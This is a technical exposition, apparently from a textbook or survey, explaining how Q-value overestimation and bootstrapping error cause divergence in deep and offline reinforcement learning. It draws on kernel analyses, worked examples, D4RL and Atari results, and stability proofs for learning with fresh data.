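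*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proves a lower bound on how far the highest estimated action value exceeds the true value. Suppose that all m actions in a state have the same true value, and that the errors in their estimates sum to zero and have mean square C > 0. Then the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). With ten actions and C = 1, the bound is ⅓, which is reached when nine estimates are too high by ⅓ and one is too low by 3. The errors don't have to be independent or come from any particular source.

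Typical errors produce a larger bias than this minimum. If the ten errors are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the expected maximum is about 1.54. The bias also usually grows with the number of actions, from about 0.56 for two actions to about 2.5 for a hundred.

Bootstrapping can compound the bias. Suppose all rewards are zero and γ = 0.99, so every action's true value is zero. The first backup produces an average target of 0.99 × 1.54 = 1.52. If new errors of the same size form around this raised estimate, the next target is 0.99 × (1.52 + 1.54) = 3.03, and the one after that is 4.52. The estimate approaches 0.99 × 1.54/(1 − 0.99), or about 152, and gets almost two thirds of the way there in 100 backups. At γ = 0.9, the limit would be only about 14.

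The figure of 152 assumes that errors form again around the current estimate at every backup. This wouldn't happen if the estimates were stored in a table. Estimates for recorded actions would settle as the learner reread the data, and entries for missing actions would keep their initial values, so with zero rewards no estimate could rise above the largest initial value. In a neural network, an update that raises the value of a recorded action can also raise the values of unseen actions. This makes the assumption more plausible, but experiments are needed to find out how far it holds.

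Overestimation doesn't require random noise. Van Hasselt and colleagues illustrated this with ten actions whose true values were equal in any given state. They fitted a polynomial for each action to exact values at a few states, leaving out a different pair of neighbouring states each time. The highest of the ten curves lay above the true value almost everywhere. More flexible polynomials passed through every sample but were less accurate between samples, and overestimated more. A larger network that fits the recorded data better may therefore not estimate the values of unrecorded actions any better.

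In practice, overestimation raises some action values more than others, and bootstrapping spreads these false differences to earlier states. If it raised all values equally, the ranking of actions would stay the same and the policy would be unharmed. Even with fresh data, DQN's estimates in six Atari games ended up well above the returns its policies earned. In the two games with the most extreme overestimation, scores dropped when the overestimation began.

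The standard remedy for overestimation, Double Q-learning, trains two sets of values and uses one to choose the next action and the other to evaluate it, so an action that the first set overrates by chance is evaluated independently. Double DQN, the 2015 adaptation to deep networks, evaluates the action with the target network, a delayed copy of the network that chooses it. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) note in *Deep Double Q-learning* that the copy makes many of the same errors as the original, so some overestimation remains. They instead trained two value functions on different minibatches, which reduced overestimation further and beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games.

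Those agents collected new data throughout. With a frozen buffer, two networks trained on the same transitions lack data on the same actions, and they may well extrapolate in the same direction. Even if their errors were independent, the second network's estimate for an untried action would still be a guess. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore treats offline overestimation as the familiar DQN problem with the added difficulty that the selected action may lie outside the data.

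### How the errors accumulate

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, give a recursion that also covers the errors a network makes when it fits its targets. Let Q_k be the estimate after k rounds of computing targets and fitting them, and write TQ for the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for Q*, computed with Q. They define two errors:

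ζ_k(s, a) = |Q_k(s, a) − Q*(s, a)|, the total error

δ_k(s, a) = |Q_k(s, a) − TQ_{k−1}(s, a)|, the new error made in round k

The total error then satisfies

ζ_k(s, a) ≤ δ_k(s, a) + γ E[ maxₐ′ ζ_{k−1}(s′, a′) ]

This follows because Q_k differs from TQ_{k−1} by δ_k, and TQ_{k−1} differs from Q* only in using Q_{k−1} instead of Q* at the next state. The maxima of Q_{k−1} and Q* over actions at that state differ by at most the largest difference between the two functions at any single action, which gives the second term.

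Training directly reduces δ_k only at the recorded pairs, where the loss is δ_k squared, apart from sampling noise. But the maximum on the right-hand side covers all actions, recorded or not. A recorded pair can therefore have a small training loss and a large total error, because the network has closely fitted a bad target. If δ_k is at most d everywhere, the total error can reach d/(1 − γ) in the long run, or 100d at γ = 0.99.

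The recursion is an upper bound, so errors may accumulate but need not. Errors in opposite directions could cancel, which the bound doesn't account for because it uses absolute values. The maximum in the target makes cancellation less likely because it repeatedly selects overestimates. Kumar and colleagues call the resulting error bootstrapping error. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) starts from a similar recursion that also includes a term for the difference between the optimal policy and the learned one.

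### SAC on expert data

Kumar and colleagues tested SAC on fixed datasets from an expert at HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward by running forward. The data already contained good behaviour, yet the trained policies had negative returns, while the critic's values were so large and positive that they had to be plotted on a logarithmic scale.

In *Data-driven deep reinforcement learning*, a post about the work, Kumar (2019) reports that none of the runs succeeded. The values diverged in some runs. In others they settled at incorrect finite values, and the final policies performed much worse than the dataset's average.

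The return rose and then fell sharply during training, and going from 10,000 to 100,000 samples didn't fix the problem. The drop resembles overfitting, but overfitting should lessen with more data. Unseen actions would explain why the extra data didn't help, because ten times as much data from the same expert mostly repeats the same actions and gives no more information about what happens when the robot does something else.

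The test alone can't rule out the deadly triad, since more data wouldn't fix that either. It does suggest that ordinary overestimation isn't the whole problem, because standard SAC already counters overestimation by training two critics and building its target from the lower of their two estimates.

### Why expert data can be worse than random data

Comparing datasets gives better evidence that unseen actions are responsible. Kumar and colleagues trained TD3, a successor to DDPG that uses the lower of two critics' estimates, separately on a million transitions from a near-optimal policy and a million from a policy that acted uniformly at random. TD3 often did well on the random data and failed on the near-optimal data. They argue that random behaviour makes all actions equally likely, so no action is out of distribution, whereas optimal data "does not illustrate mistakes".

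Unlike an imitator, a critic needs examples of mistakes to learn which actions are bad. In the example at the start of this section, a single recorded fall at action 1 would have shown that the straight line was wrong, but expert data never includes one.

Fujimoto and colleagues give a two-state example in which perfect data leads to a bad policy. Action 1 in state 0 gives a reward of 1 and leads to state 1, and action 0 in state 1 gives no reward and leads back to state 0. No other choice gives a reward, so the best policy alternates between these two actions, and the batch contains exactly these two transitions. The learner estimates the value of an action by averaging over its recorded uses in similar states. Because each action was recorded only once, its estimated value is the same in both states. At γ = 0.9, action 1 is valued at 5.26 and action 0 at 4.74. Both values are correct for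 the recorded state-action pairs, but the greedy policy now picks action 1 in state 1 as well, where it gives no reward.

In that example, the learner used only recorded actions in its targets. If it took the maximum over all actions, as DQN does, the value of action 1 would satisfy Q = 1 + 0.9Q and converge to 10. That is the return for earning a reward at every step, but no policy can earn a reward more often than every other step.

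Random data can also be inadequate, because a random policy may never reach the states that matter. Fujimoto and colleagues found that DDPG could learn from just 5,000 random steps on two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-joint arm. Random movement explores enough in those tasks, but usually not in harder ones. Results from *D4RL* (2020), a widely used collection of offline datasets, show both effects. The "medium-expert" data in the table combine transitions from an expert and a partly trained policy, and each score is the average return over three runs.

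| Simulated robot | Offline SAC, random data | Offline SAC, medium-expert data | Imitation, medium-expert data | SAC collecting its own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,502 | −56 | 4,169 | 12,135 |
| Hopper | 348 | 33 | 3,621 | 3,234 |
| Walker2d | 192 | −5 | 297 | 4,592 |

On all three robots, offline SAC learned more from random data than from medium-expert data, half of which came from an expert. The medium-expert data were good enough to learn from on HalfCheetah and Hopper, since plain imitation did well with them there. On Hopper and Walker2d, though, SAC's scores from random data were also very low. A random policy soon makes these robots fall over, which ends the episode, so the random data contain little about walking or hopping.

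Adding bad actions to the data isn't enough either. The "medium-replay" dataset for HalfCheetah contains many of them, because it is the replay buffer of an agent trained from scratch to a middling level. Offline SAC scored −581 on it, worse than on the medium-expert data, while imitation scored 4,492. One possible reason is that a learning agent takes its worst actions early in training, in the states that a poor policy reaches. In the states it reaches later, the buffer may contain few actions besides those of a fairly competent policy, so the critic again has to extrapolate to the others.

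## How errors feed on themselves inside a neural Q-network

When a neural Q-network overestimates the value of an unrecorded action, the error can grow because training on recorded actions also changes that estimate. When the estimate rises, so do the targets that use it, and the next update may be as large as the last one or larger. Depending on how closely the network ties its estimates for recorded and unrecorded actions together, they can stop rising early, level off at an absurdly high value, or grow without limit.

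### How often deep Q-networks diverge while still collecting data

The classic examples of divergence use approximators with only a few weights, chosen to produce it. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games to find out how common divergence is in ordinary deep networks. They combined four kinds of target, three target lengths, four network sizes and seven ways of sampling the buffer, and ran each of the 336 settings three times on every game. The agents kept playing throughout, so their buffers kept receiving new transitions.

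The study counted a run as soft-diverging if any estimate exceeded 100 in absolute value, the limit on true values for rewards between −1 and 1 at γ = 0.99. None of the more than 57,000 runs produced an infinite value, but 61% of those using plain Q-learning soft-diverged. Estimates often passed a million and later fell back below 100. The networks' flexibility may have brought them down, since the two-state example behaves the same way once it has a second learnable number. New data may also have lowered them, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

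Double DQN evaluates the next action with the delayed copy of the network, which limits overestimation and keeps the target fixed between refreshes. To separate these two effects, van Hasselt and colleagues added "inverse double Q-learning", which chooses the next action with the copy and evaluates it with the network in training. This method limits overestimation but lets the target move with every update, and it soft-diverged in 33% of runs. The two variants that evaluate with the copy were the most stable, so overestimation and moving targets both seem to contribute.

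The study also varied each member of the deadly triad. The table gives the share of runs that soft-diverged.

| Change | Plain Q-learning | Double Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards added up before bootstrapping: from 1 to 10 | 94% → 21% | also fell |
| Sampling: from uniform to strongly prioritised | 52% → 77% | 2% → 23% |
| Network: from small to larger | 53% → 67% | about 10% throughout |

Prioritised sampling replays transitions with large errors more often, which moves the data distribution further from what any policy would produce. The effects of prioritised sampling and of less bootstrapping both match the predictions of the linear theory. The effect of network size surprised van Hasselt and colleagues, who had expected larger networks to diverge less because they would behave more like tables, with less interference between states.

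Soft divergence usually went with low scores. Some plain Q-learning runs had estimates around 1,000 and still played reasonably well, probably because the estimates still ranked the actions correctly. The larger networks gave the best scores but also, with plain Q-learning, the most unrealistic values.

### How training on one action changes the value of another

A gradient step on a recorded pair x = (s, a) adds αδ∇Q(x) to the weights. Here α is the step size, δ is the target minus the estimate, and ∇Q(x) lists how much Q(x) changes with each weight. If the step is small, the value of any other pair y changes by

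αδ k(y, x), with k(y, x) = ∇Q(y) · ∇Q(x)

The function k is the neural tangent kernel. It is large when the same weights strongly affect the Q-values of two state-action pairs in the same direction. In a table, k is 1 between a pair and itself and 0 between different pairs. For a linear approximator, k is the dot product of the two pairs' feature vectors.

Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, used the kernel to put the whole deadly triad into one formula. If Q stands for the vector of all action values, an average update is approximately

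Q ← Q + αKD(TQ − Q)

K is the matrix of kernel values and represents the effect of function approximation. D is a diagonal matrix of how frequently each state-action pair appears in the buffer. TQ, the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for Q*, introduces bootstrapping. A pair missing from the buffer has a zero in D, so its own error never enters the update. But its row of K is usually not zero, so training on other pairs still changes its value.

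With a constant kernel and a small enough step size, the values provably converge to Q* if every state-action pair's own correction is at least (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times the combined influence of all other pairs. This factor is 199 at γ = 0.99, and a dataset with missing pairs can't satisfy the condition at all. Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that successful algorithms routinely violate the condition, so a violation doesn't imply divergence. But they describe how divergence could start if the network generalises too strongly. A small upward bias in the missing pairs' values would raise the targets for recorded pairs, and fitting those targets would raise the missing pairs' values again.

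### A runaway with two actions

The smallest example of this loop has one state and two actions. Action 1, which is in the data, gives a reward of 0 and returns to the same state. Action 2, which is not in the data, gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode. Both actions are worth 0, but the network initially estimates the value of action 2 at 5.

Suppose Q₁ starts at 0, Q₂ starts at 5, and γ is 0.99. The target for action 1 is 0.99 times the larger of the two values, so the first error is 0.99 × 5 − 0 = 4.95. Training raises Q₁ to reduce this error. Let κ (kappa) be the amount Q₂ rises when training raises Q₁ by one unit. The target then rises by γκ, and the error changes by γκ − 1.

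If γκ is below 1, the error shrinks to zero, and by then Q₁ has risen by 4.95/(1 − γκ).

| κ | Final value of Q₁ (true value 0) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.95 |
| 0.5 | 9.8 |
| 0.9 | about 45 |
| 1 | 495 |
| 1.02 | none: it diverges |

With κ = 0, the network behaves like a table, and the initial error passes to action 1 almost unchanged. With κ = 0.9, the error becomes nine times as large, but nothing diverges. Above κ = 1/γ, or about 1.01, each update increases the error it should reduce.

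Early in training, it is hard to tell whether Q₁ is diverging or approaching a large finite limit. With a step size of 0.1, Q₁ reaches 47 after 100 updates if κ = 1 and 52 if κ = 1.02. After 10,000 updates, the values are 495 and about 9 million. Changing the long-run outcome in either case would take a recording of action 2, not more recordings of action 1.

An underestimate doesn't start the loop. If the network initially estimates the value of action 2 as −5, the maximum selects action 1, and Q₁ stays at its correct value of zero. The values also can't diverge downward, because the maximum switches to action 1 as soon as Q₂ falls below Q₁.

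In terms of the kernel, κ is k(x₂, x₁)/k(x₁, x₁), where x₁ is the recorded state-action pair and x₂ is the unrecorded one. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this ratio is at most the length of ∇Q(x₂) divided by the length of ∇Q(x₁). So κ can exceed 1 only if the value of the unrecorded action is more sensitive to the weights than the value of the recorded one, as in the two-state example, where the features are 1 and 2.

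### The eigenvalue test for a whole dataset

Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, extended this reasoning to a fixed dataset of many transitions and called the loop self-excitation. Let X be the list of recorded state-action pairs. Let X* be the list of pairs that the targets use, each made up of a recorded next state and the action that the learned policy prefers there. The vector of errors, now written as estimate minus target, is

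u = Q(X) − r − γQ(X*)

A gradient step of size η on the squared errors, with the targets treated as constants, changes the weights by −η times the sum of uⱼ∇Q(xⱼ) over all recorded pairs xⱼ. Write G(X, X) for the matrix of kernel values among the recorded pairs, and G(X*, X) for the kernel values between the target pairs and the recorded pairs. To first order, the step changes the estimates Q(X) by −ηG(X, X)u and the values Q(X*) by −ηG(X*, X)u. Substituting both changes into the definition of u gives

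u ← (I + ηA)u, with A = γG(X*, X) − G(X, X)

The first term of A describes how far training moves the targets, and the second describes how far it moves the estimates. The rewards do not appear in A. They affect the size of the initial errors, but as long as the policy's preferred actions stay the same, whether those errors grow depends only on γ and the kernel.

An eigenvector of A is a pattern of errors across the dataset that keeps its shape while each step multiplies its size by 1 + ηλ, where λ is the eigenvalue. The pattern grows if λ has a positive real part, so Yue and colleagues use the largest eigenvalue as a test for divergence. With one recorded pair, A is the number k(x, x)(γκ − 1), which is positive exactly when κ exceeds 1/γ.

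The corresponding matrix in the analysis of linear TD has the opposite sign, so positive eigenvalues indicate stability there. The tests otherwise agree. For the two-state example with equal sampling, the eigenvalues of A are 0 and 6γ − 5, so the errors grow when γ exceeds 5/6, the same threshold as before.

With many transitions, errors can run away even if no single recorded pair strongly affects an unrecorded one. Suppose there are 100 recorded pairs, each with a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0.1 with each of the others. If all their errors are equal, one step moves each estimate in proportion to 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9. If every target pair has a kernel value of 0.12 with each recorded pair and the discount factor is 0.99, the targets move in proportion to 0.99 × 100 × 0.12 = 11.88. The targets move faster than the estimates, so the errors grow. This happens because the recorded pairs'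 small effects on each target all have the same sign and add up. It doesn't require the target pairs' values to be unusually sensitive to the weights.

Yue and colleagues checked the test on D4RL datasets, using TD3 with its target network replaced by the current critic. They varied the discount factor γ because a larger γ increases the first term of A. The runs with a positive largest eigenvalue were the ones whose estimates eventually passed a million. Within a run, the estimates stayed stable until the eigenvalue rose to a large positive number. They rescaled the kernel to remove its overall size, so the rise didn't simply reflect growing weights.

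### How fast the values grow

In a linear approximator the kernel is constant, and a positive eigenvalue makes the errors grow exponentially. In a deep network the kernel grows with the weights. In an L-layer network with negligible bias terms and ReLU activations, which set negative inputs to zero, multiplying all the weights by p multiplies the output by about pᴸ and the kernel by about p²⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾. Larger Q-values therefore come with a larger kernel, which makes the next increase larger still.

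With ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the errors grow in proportion to

1 / (1 − ct)^(L/(2L − 2))

where t counts training steps and c is a constant that depends on the eigenvalue and the step size. This expression becomes infinite at a finite time, t = 1/c. For a two-layer network the exponent is 1, so the reciprocal of the error falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the moment of the crash.

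Yue and colleagues predicted when a Q-network's training would crash by extrapolating the growth of its error. The error grew too quickly to measure on the D4RL tasks, so they built a toy task in which an agent moves around a plane in steps of 0.01 and every reward is zero. The dataset held 100 random state-action pairs, and the network had two layers with 200 hidden units. They fitted a line to the reciprocal of the error between steps 450 and 500. The line reached zero, which corresponds to infinite error, at step 605. When they continued training, the network's values and weights stopped being valid numbers at that step. Every true value in this task is zero, so the error grew entirely from the network's own initial estimates.

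Most deep reinforcement learning uses the Adam optimiser, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. Each weight therefore moves by about the learning rate η per step however large its gradient becomes, so a growing kernel no longer speeds up the weights. The theory predicts that the length of the weight vector grows linearly with the number of steps t, and that the values of an L-layer network grow as tᴸ. Yue and colleagues found both patterns on D4RL with three-layer critics, whose estimates grew as t³. Such values grow without limit but don't become infinite after a finite number of steps, so they can look merely inflated when training stops.

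### Why the learned policy moves to extreme actions

The derivation assumes that the policy's preferred actions have settled. If they keep changing, the matrix A changes with them, and an eigenvalue that is positive at one moment may not stay positive. Yue and colleagues observed on D4RL that the preferred actions eventually settled, always at the edge of the allowed range.

Their explanation is that a ReLU network becomes linear far from the origin, so its output there is very sensitive to its weights. They prove for a two-layer network that the kernel between an input and a scaled-up copy of it grows at least in proportion to the scale. In a two-dimensional example, a small change to the output at (0.1, 0.2) changed the output at (4, 4) by about 4.5 times as much. The second point is about 25 times as far from the origin, which is further than action limits would usually allow, but a change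 only 1.01 times as large is enough for errors to run away. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, limits how much an update at one point can change the output at another.

Once the policy has selected the extreme actions, it also keeps selecting them, because each update raises their values more than those of other actions. The next update then uses them again. This may be why the policy stops changing during divergence, although Yue and colleagues say they don't fully understand why training reaches such a steady state.

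### Divergence with target networks and recorded actions

Yue and colleagues also left target networks out of their analysis. Adding one to the two-action example doesn't change the threshold. Suppose the network fits Q₁ completely to γQ₂ before each refresh of the target network. Q₁ then rises by the current error and Q₂ rises by κ times as much, so the new error is γκ times the old one. At κ = 1.02 the error still grows by about 1% per refresh, and at κ = 0.9 the value still settles at about 45.

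With more than one recorded pair, a target network can determine whether training converges or diverges, as it does in Baird's star. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2026) extends the kernel analysis to frozen targets and changing minibatches. Its formulas assume infinitely wide networks, whose kernel stays constant during training, so they leave out the kernel growth that caused the crash at step 605. The paper also cites a 2024 proof by Che and colleagues that, under mild assumptions, periodic target updates make linear networks with more weights than data points converge on a fixed dataset. The two-action example must violate those assumptions, since it diverges even with two weights and one recorded pair.

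Standard target networks don't always prevent the runaway. In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (2024), Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues collected 1,000 random samples of a simple task, in which a simulated finger spins an object, and then trained SAC on them for up to 100,000 updates without new data. The agent had the usual target network and pair of critics. Its values started at a reasonable level but then diverged drastically, even for the recorded state-action pairs, and longer training made the divergence worse.

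The 1,000 samples came from random behaviour, but they still cover a continuous space thinly. Hussing and colleagues tested whether unseen actions caused the divergence by adding a penalty that kept the policy close to the recorded actions. The divergence became much smaller but did not disappear. The penalty still allows some deviation, so unseen actions may also explain the remaining divergence. The eigenvalue test suggests another possible cause. It doesn't require the actions in X* to be unrecorded, so even recorded actions can cause growth if training updates their values too rarely.

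Hussing and colleagues propose that overestimated actions trigger large gradients and that the running averages in Adam, the optimiser, then keep pushing the values up. Their evidence for Adam's role is preliminary because Adam's average of squared gradients grew along with the values, which would also happen if the values were growing for some other reason. According to a theorem by Yue and colleagues, Adam changes how fast the values grow but not whether they grow. But the theorem assumes an infinitesimal step size, so it can't rule out an effect of momentum at the step sizes people use.

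Self-excitation explains this failure better than overfitting does. When Hussing and colleagues let an agent collect data but made 32 updates per step, the values diverged at unpredictable times, and the critic's training loss became very large when they did. Self-excitation would produce this large loss because the targets move away faster than the estimates can follow. An overfitted critic would instead match its targets closely on the recorded data and go wrong elsewhere.

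Randomly removing transitions from a dataset also makes divergence more likely. Yue and colleagues kept a random 1% of the transitions in nine D4RL datasets, and values then diverged in every offline algorithm they tested, including some designed to stay near the recorded actions. In a complete trajectory, the state reached by one transition is the starting state of the next, so training regularly corrects at least one action value there. When only a random sample is kept, many next states never appear as starting states, so training never directly corrects any of their action values.

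### Larger value networks

The largest network in van Hasselt and colleagues' study had 512 units in its final hidden layer. In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained SAC with critics that had two hidden layers of 2,048 units each and no normalisation. Their agents collected new data but made between 2 and 16 updates per step instead of the usual one, which made training somewhat closer to learning from a fixed dataset. Runs stopped automatically when the critic's loss passed 100 million or its average value passed a million.

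With four updates per step, the guard stopped 31 of 64 runs on the Walker2d robot within 80,000 steps, and 11 of 32 on the four-legged Ant. It stopped none of the 40 runs on three other robots. With 16 updates per step, it stopped all ten runs with wide critics on Walker2d and none of the 24 runs with standard critics, which have 256 units per layer. The wide critics also trained on larger minibatches, so width may not be the only cause. The runs that finished were not necessarily stable. With four updates per step, values were still rising at the end of 30 of the 33 completed Walker2d runs.

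The runs on each robot differed only in their random seeds, but Bu and colleagues could partly predict which would fail first from how fast their values grew up to step 15,000. In pairwise comparisons, the run with faster early growth failed first 78% of the time on Walker2d and 98% on Ant. The share of inactive units in the network, a common warning sign of failing critics, predicted this no better than chance. On HalfCheetah, critics with more than three quarters of their units inactive kept learning, and their values stayed in the hundreds.

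The shape of the growth is also consistent with the theory. A constant kernel would make the logarithm of the values rise in a straight line, while Yue and colleagues' polynomial growth under Adam would make it bend downward. It bent downward in all 72 failing runs that Bu and colleagues examined. The size of the growth roughly fits too. On Walker2d, the values of failing runs grew by a median factor of 122 between step 15,000 and the stop, which came 18,000 to 65,000 steps later. Cubic growth from the start of learning at step 5,000 would give factors between 22 and 420 over those periods. This is only a loose check, because a straight line also fits most of the runs fairly well and the theory doesn't cover a growing buffer.

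Other recent work on scaling also reports that weights and values grow together. *Scaling CrossQ with Weight Normalization* (2025) studies CrossQ, an online actor-critic algorithm without target networks. It links poor runs to exploding errors in the value estimates, and finds that the critic's weights grow far more in CrossQ than in the algorithms it was compared with, especially with many updates per step.

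Some large critics fail on fixed data for what seems to be a different reason. In *TQL*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) trained transformer critics offline with a policy that stayed close to the recorded actions. In one case, enlarging the critic cut the average success rate from 46% to 6%. They traced the failure to the transformer's attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input contributes. In larger critics, almost all the weight went to a few parts of the state and action. When they added a loss term that kept the attention spread out, larger critics outperformed smaller ones by up to 43%. A critic can therefore fail because of its network's internal structure, even when the policy has little freedom to exploit unseen actions.

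Deeper networks can also fail because training barely changes their value estimates. In *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), DQN and its extension Rainbow performed worse as their networks grew, and the gradients in the deepest networks shrank almost to zero. The kernel is a product of two gradients, so it shrinks too, and training then has little effect on the value of any action, whether or not the dataset contains it.

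## Why fresh data keeps replay-buffer methods working

An agent that keeps acting will eventually try the actions it overestimates. Suppose a Q-network gives an untried action the highest value in some state. Acting greedily, the agent takes that action the next time it reaches the state. The result is worse than the network predicted, the transition goes into the replay buffer, and training on it lowers the estimate until another action looks better. Underestimates aren't corrected this way because the agent avoids actions it underestimates, which is one reason agents also take some random actions.

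### The two-action example with fresh data

In the two-action example, where both actions are worth 0, training on action 1 alone made the values diverge when each unit added to Q₁ raised Q₂ by κ = 1.02. Two weights are enough to reproduce this:

Q₁ = w₁ and Q₂ = 1.02w₁ + w₂, starting from w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 5

Now suppose the agent also tries action 2, and each update uses one sample of each action. As long as Q₂ is the larger value, the target for action 1 is 0.99Q₂, as before, and the error is 0.99Q₂ − Q₁. Action 2 ends the episode with a reward of 0, so its target is 0 and its error is −Q₂. Adding the effects of both samples gives

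change in Q₁ = α[(0.99Q₂ − Q₁) − 1.02Q₂] = −α(Q₁ + 0.03Q₂)

change in Q₂ = α[1.02(0.99Q₂ − Q₁) − 2.04Q₂] = −α(1.02Q₁ + 1.03Q₂)

where α is the step size and 2.04 is 1.02² + 1, the effect on Q₂ of training on action 2 itself. In the first update, with α = 0.1, the sample of action 1 raises Q₂ by 0.50 and the sample of action 2 lowers it by 1.02.

| Updates | Q₁, action 1 only | Q₂, action 1 only | Q₁, both actions | Q₂, both actions |
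|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 10.1 | −0.06 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 25 | 31 | −0.005 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 52 | 58 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Both values now return to zero. The same happens for every κ that caused divergence before, if the step size is small enough. The two eigenvalues of the combined update have a product of 1 and a sum of −(κ² − 0.99κ + 2), which is negative for every κ, so the errors shrink.

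Much less data on action 2 would also stop the divergence, but more slowly. With one sample of action 2 for every 99 of action 1, Q₁ first climbs to about 45 and then takes about 7,000 updates to fall back below 1. A greedy agent would usually do better, because it takes action 2 whenever Q₂ is the higher value.

### What a replay buffer contains

Most transitions in a replay buffer come from policies that were greedy or nearly greedy for a fairly recent version of the network. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained the 2015 version of DQN for 50 million frames, counting only those on which the agent chose an action. The buffer held only the latest million, or 2% of the full run, compared with 10% in the 2013 experiments, so its contents turned over about 50 times. After the first million frames, the agent took a random action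 10% of the time and the greedy one otherwise, so a full buffer held about 900,000 actions that were greedy when taken and about 100,000 random ones.

*Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) points out that DQN makes one update for every four actions, so the oldest policy in its buffer of 1,000,000 transitions is 250,000 updates old. Each update draws 32 transitions, so a transition is used 250,000 × 32 / 1,000,000 = 8 times on average before it leaves the buffer. Training on a frozen buffer for the full 12.5 million updates would use each transition 400 times on average. Even fresh data doesn't correct an overestimate instantly, since a new transition waits about 125,000 actions on average before its first use. The correction comes sooner than that only because the agent keeps repeating the mistake and storing the result.

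Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024), in *MAD-TD*, show why recent policies help stability. In the theory of linear TD learning, stability depends on the matrix D(I − γP), where D holds the sampling frequencies. For a buffer filled by several policies, this matrix splits into two parts:

Σ Dᵢ(I − γPΠ) = Σ Dᵢ(I − γPΠᵢ) + γ Σ DᵢP(Πᵢ − Π)

Here P gives the next-state probabilities, Πᵢ the actions the i-th behaviour policy takes in those states, and Π the actions the target policy takes there. The first sum on the right is what on-policy learning would produce for each behaviour policy. On-policy learning is stable, so any instability has to come from the second sum, which is zero if the behaviour and target policies agree and small if they nearly agree. With a frozen buffer, the target policy changes while the Πᵢ stay fixed, so the second sum can keep growing.

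To test how much the age of the data matters, Fedus and colleagues trained Rainbow on 14 Atari games, separately varying the buffer's capacity and the age of the oldest policy whose data it held. Every run used the same number of updates. With the usual capacity of a million transitions, median performance changed as follows relative to the standard agent.

| Age of the oldest policy, in updates | Change in performance |
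|---|---|
| 25,000 | +17% |
| 250,000 (standard) | 0 |
| 2,500,000 | −57% |
| 25,000,000 | −77% |

Part of the loss must have another cause. When the number of updates is fixed, an agent whose data are ten times older also collects only a tenth as many new transitions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of older data from the effect of less new data. Older data were also better in some cases. With a buffer of ten million transitions, cutting the oldest policy's age from 2.5 million to 250,000 updates hurt performance in two games with very rare rewards, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. In those games, agents that learned only from their newest policies' data didn't seem to find the rewards at all.

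### Linear Q-learning stays bounded if behaviour follows the weights

For decades, researchers believed that Q-learning with linear function approximation could diverge under any ordinary way of collecting data. Meyn (2023), in *Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism*, proved that it stays bounded if the agent collects its data with a suitable policy that depends on the current weights. The policy is a softmax, which gives actions with higher estimated values a higher probability:

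μ(a | s) = ε/m + (1 − ε) exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s, b))

Here m is the number of actions and ε is the share of purely random choices. The parameter β controls how strongly the policy favours the best action. It equals a constant β₀ when the length ‖w‖ of the weight vector w is below 1, and β₀/‖w‖ otherwise. Doubling a large weight vector therefore doubles all the values but leaves the policy unchanged, so the policy stays a smooth function of the weights however large they get.

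The proof extends the argument for on-policy TD learning. If β₀ is large and ε is small, the agent nearly always takes an action whose value is close to the maximum, so the behaviour policy and the greedy target policy almost coincide. Meyn first analyses a simpler algorithm, whose target uses an action sampled from μ instead of the maximum. On average, its weights satisfy

d/dt (½‖w‖²) ≤ −c‖w‖² + b‖w‖

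where c is positive and b depends on the features and the rewards. The quadratic term wins once ‖w‖ exceeds b/c, so large weights shrink.

For Q-learning itself, the target uses the maximum and the two policies don't match exactly. The proof then requires ε to be below

(1 − γ)² / [(1 − γ)² + γ²]

which is 1.2% at γ = 0.9 and only about 0.01% at γ = 0.99. DQN's 10% is nearly a thousand times too high for the guarantee at γ = 0.99. The limit seems far stricter than necessary, though. Meyn ran Q-learning on the version of Baird's star that has two actions, with an agent that acted randomly half the time and greedily otherwise. The weights converged at γ = 0.95, where the limit is about 0.3%. At γ = 0.99 they diverged, but reducing the random share made them stable again. Under Baird's original fixed policy, they diverge whenever γ is large enough.

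*Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) added a rate at which the average squared length of the weights falls into a bounded range. It uses no target network, replay buffer or weight penalty. *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives further convergence results for the same policy and conjectures that other smooth approximations of greedy behaviour would also work.

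These theorems don't cover frozen data, because they require the sampling frequencies to change with the weights. When the weights grow in a direction that favours some action, the agent starts taking that action, and the updates for it pull the weights back. With a frozen buffer, the frequencies stay fixed. Collecting the buffer with a softmax policy of this kind wouldn't help, since that policy followed an earlier learner's weights, not those being trained. The theorems don't cover DQN either, because they exclude neural networks and the data in Liu and colleagues' analysis come straight from the current policy. They do show that interaction can be enough to prevent divergence without changing the Q-learning update.

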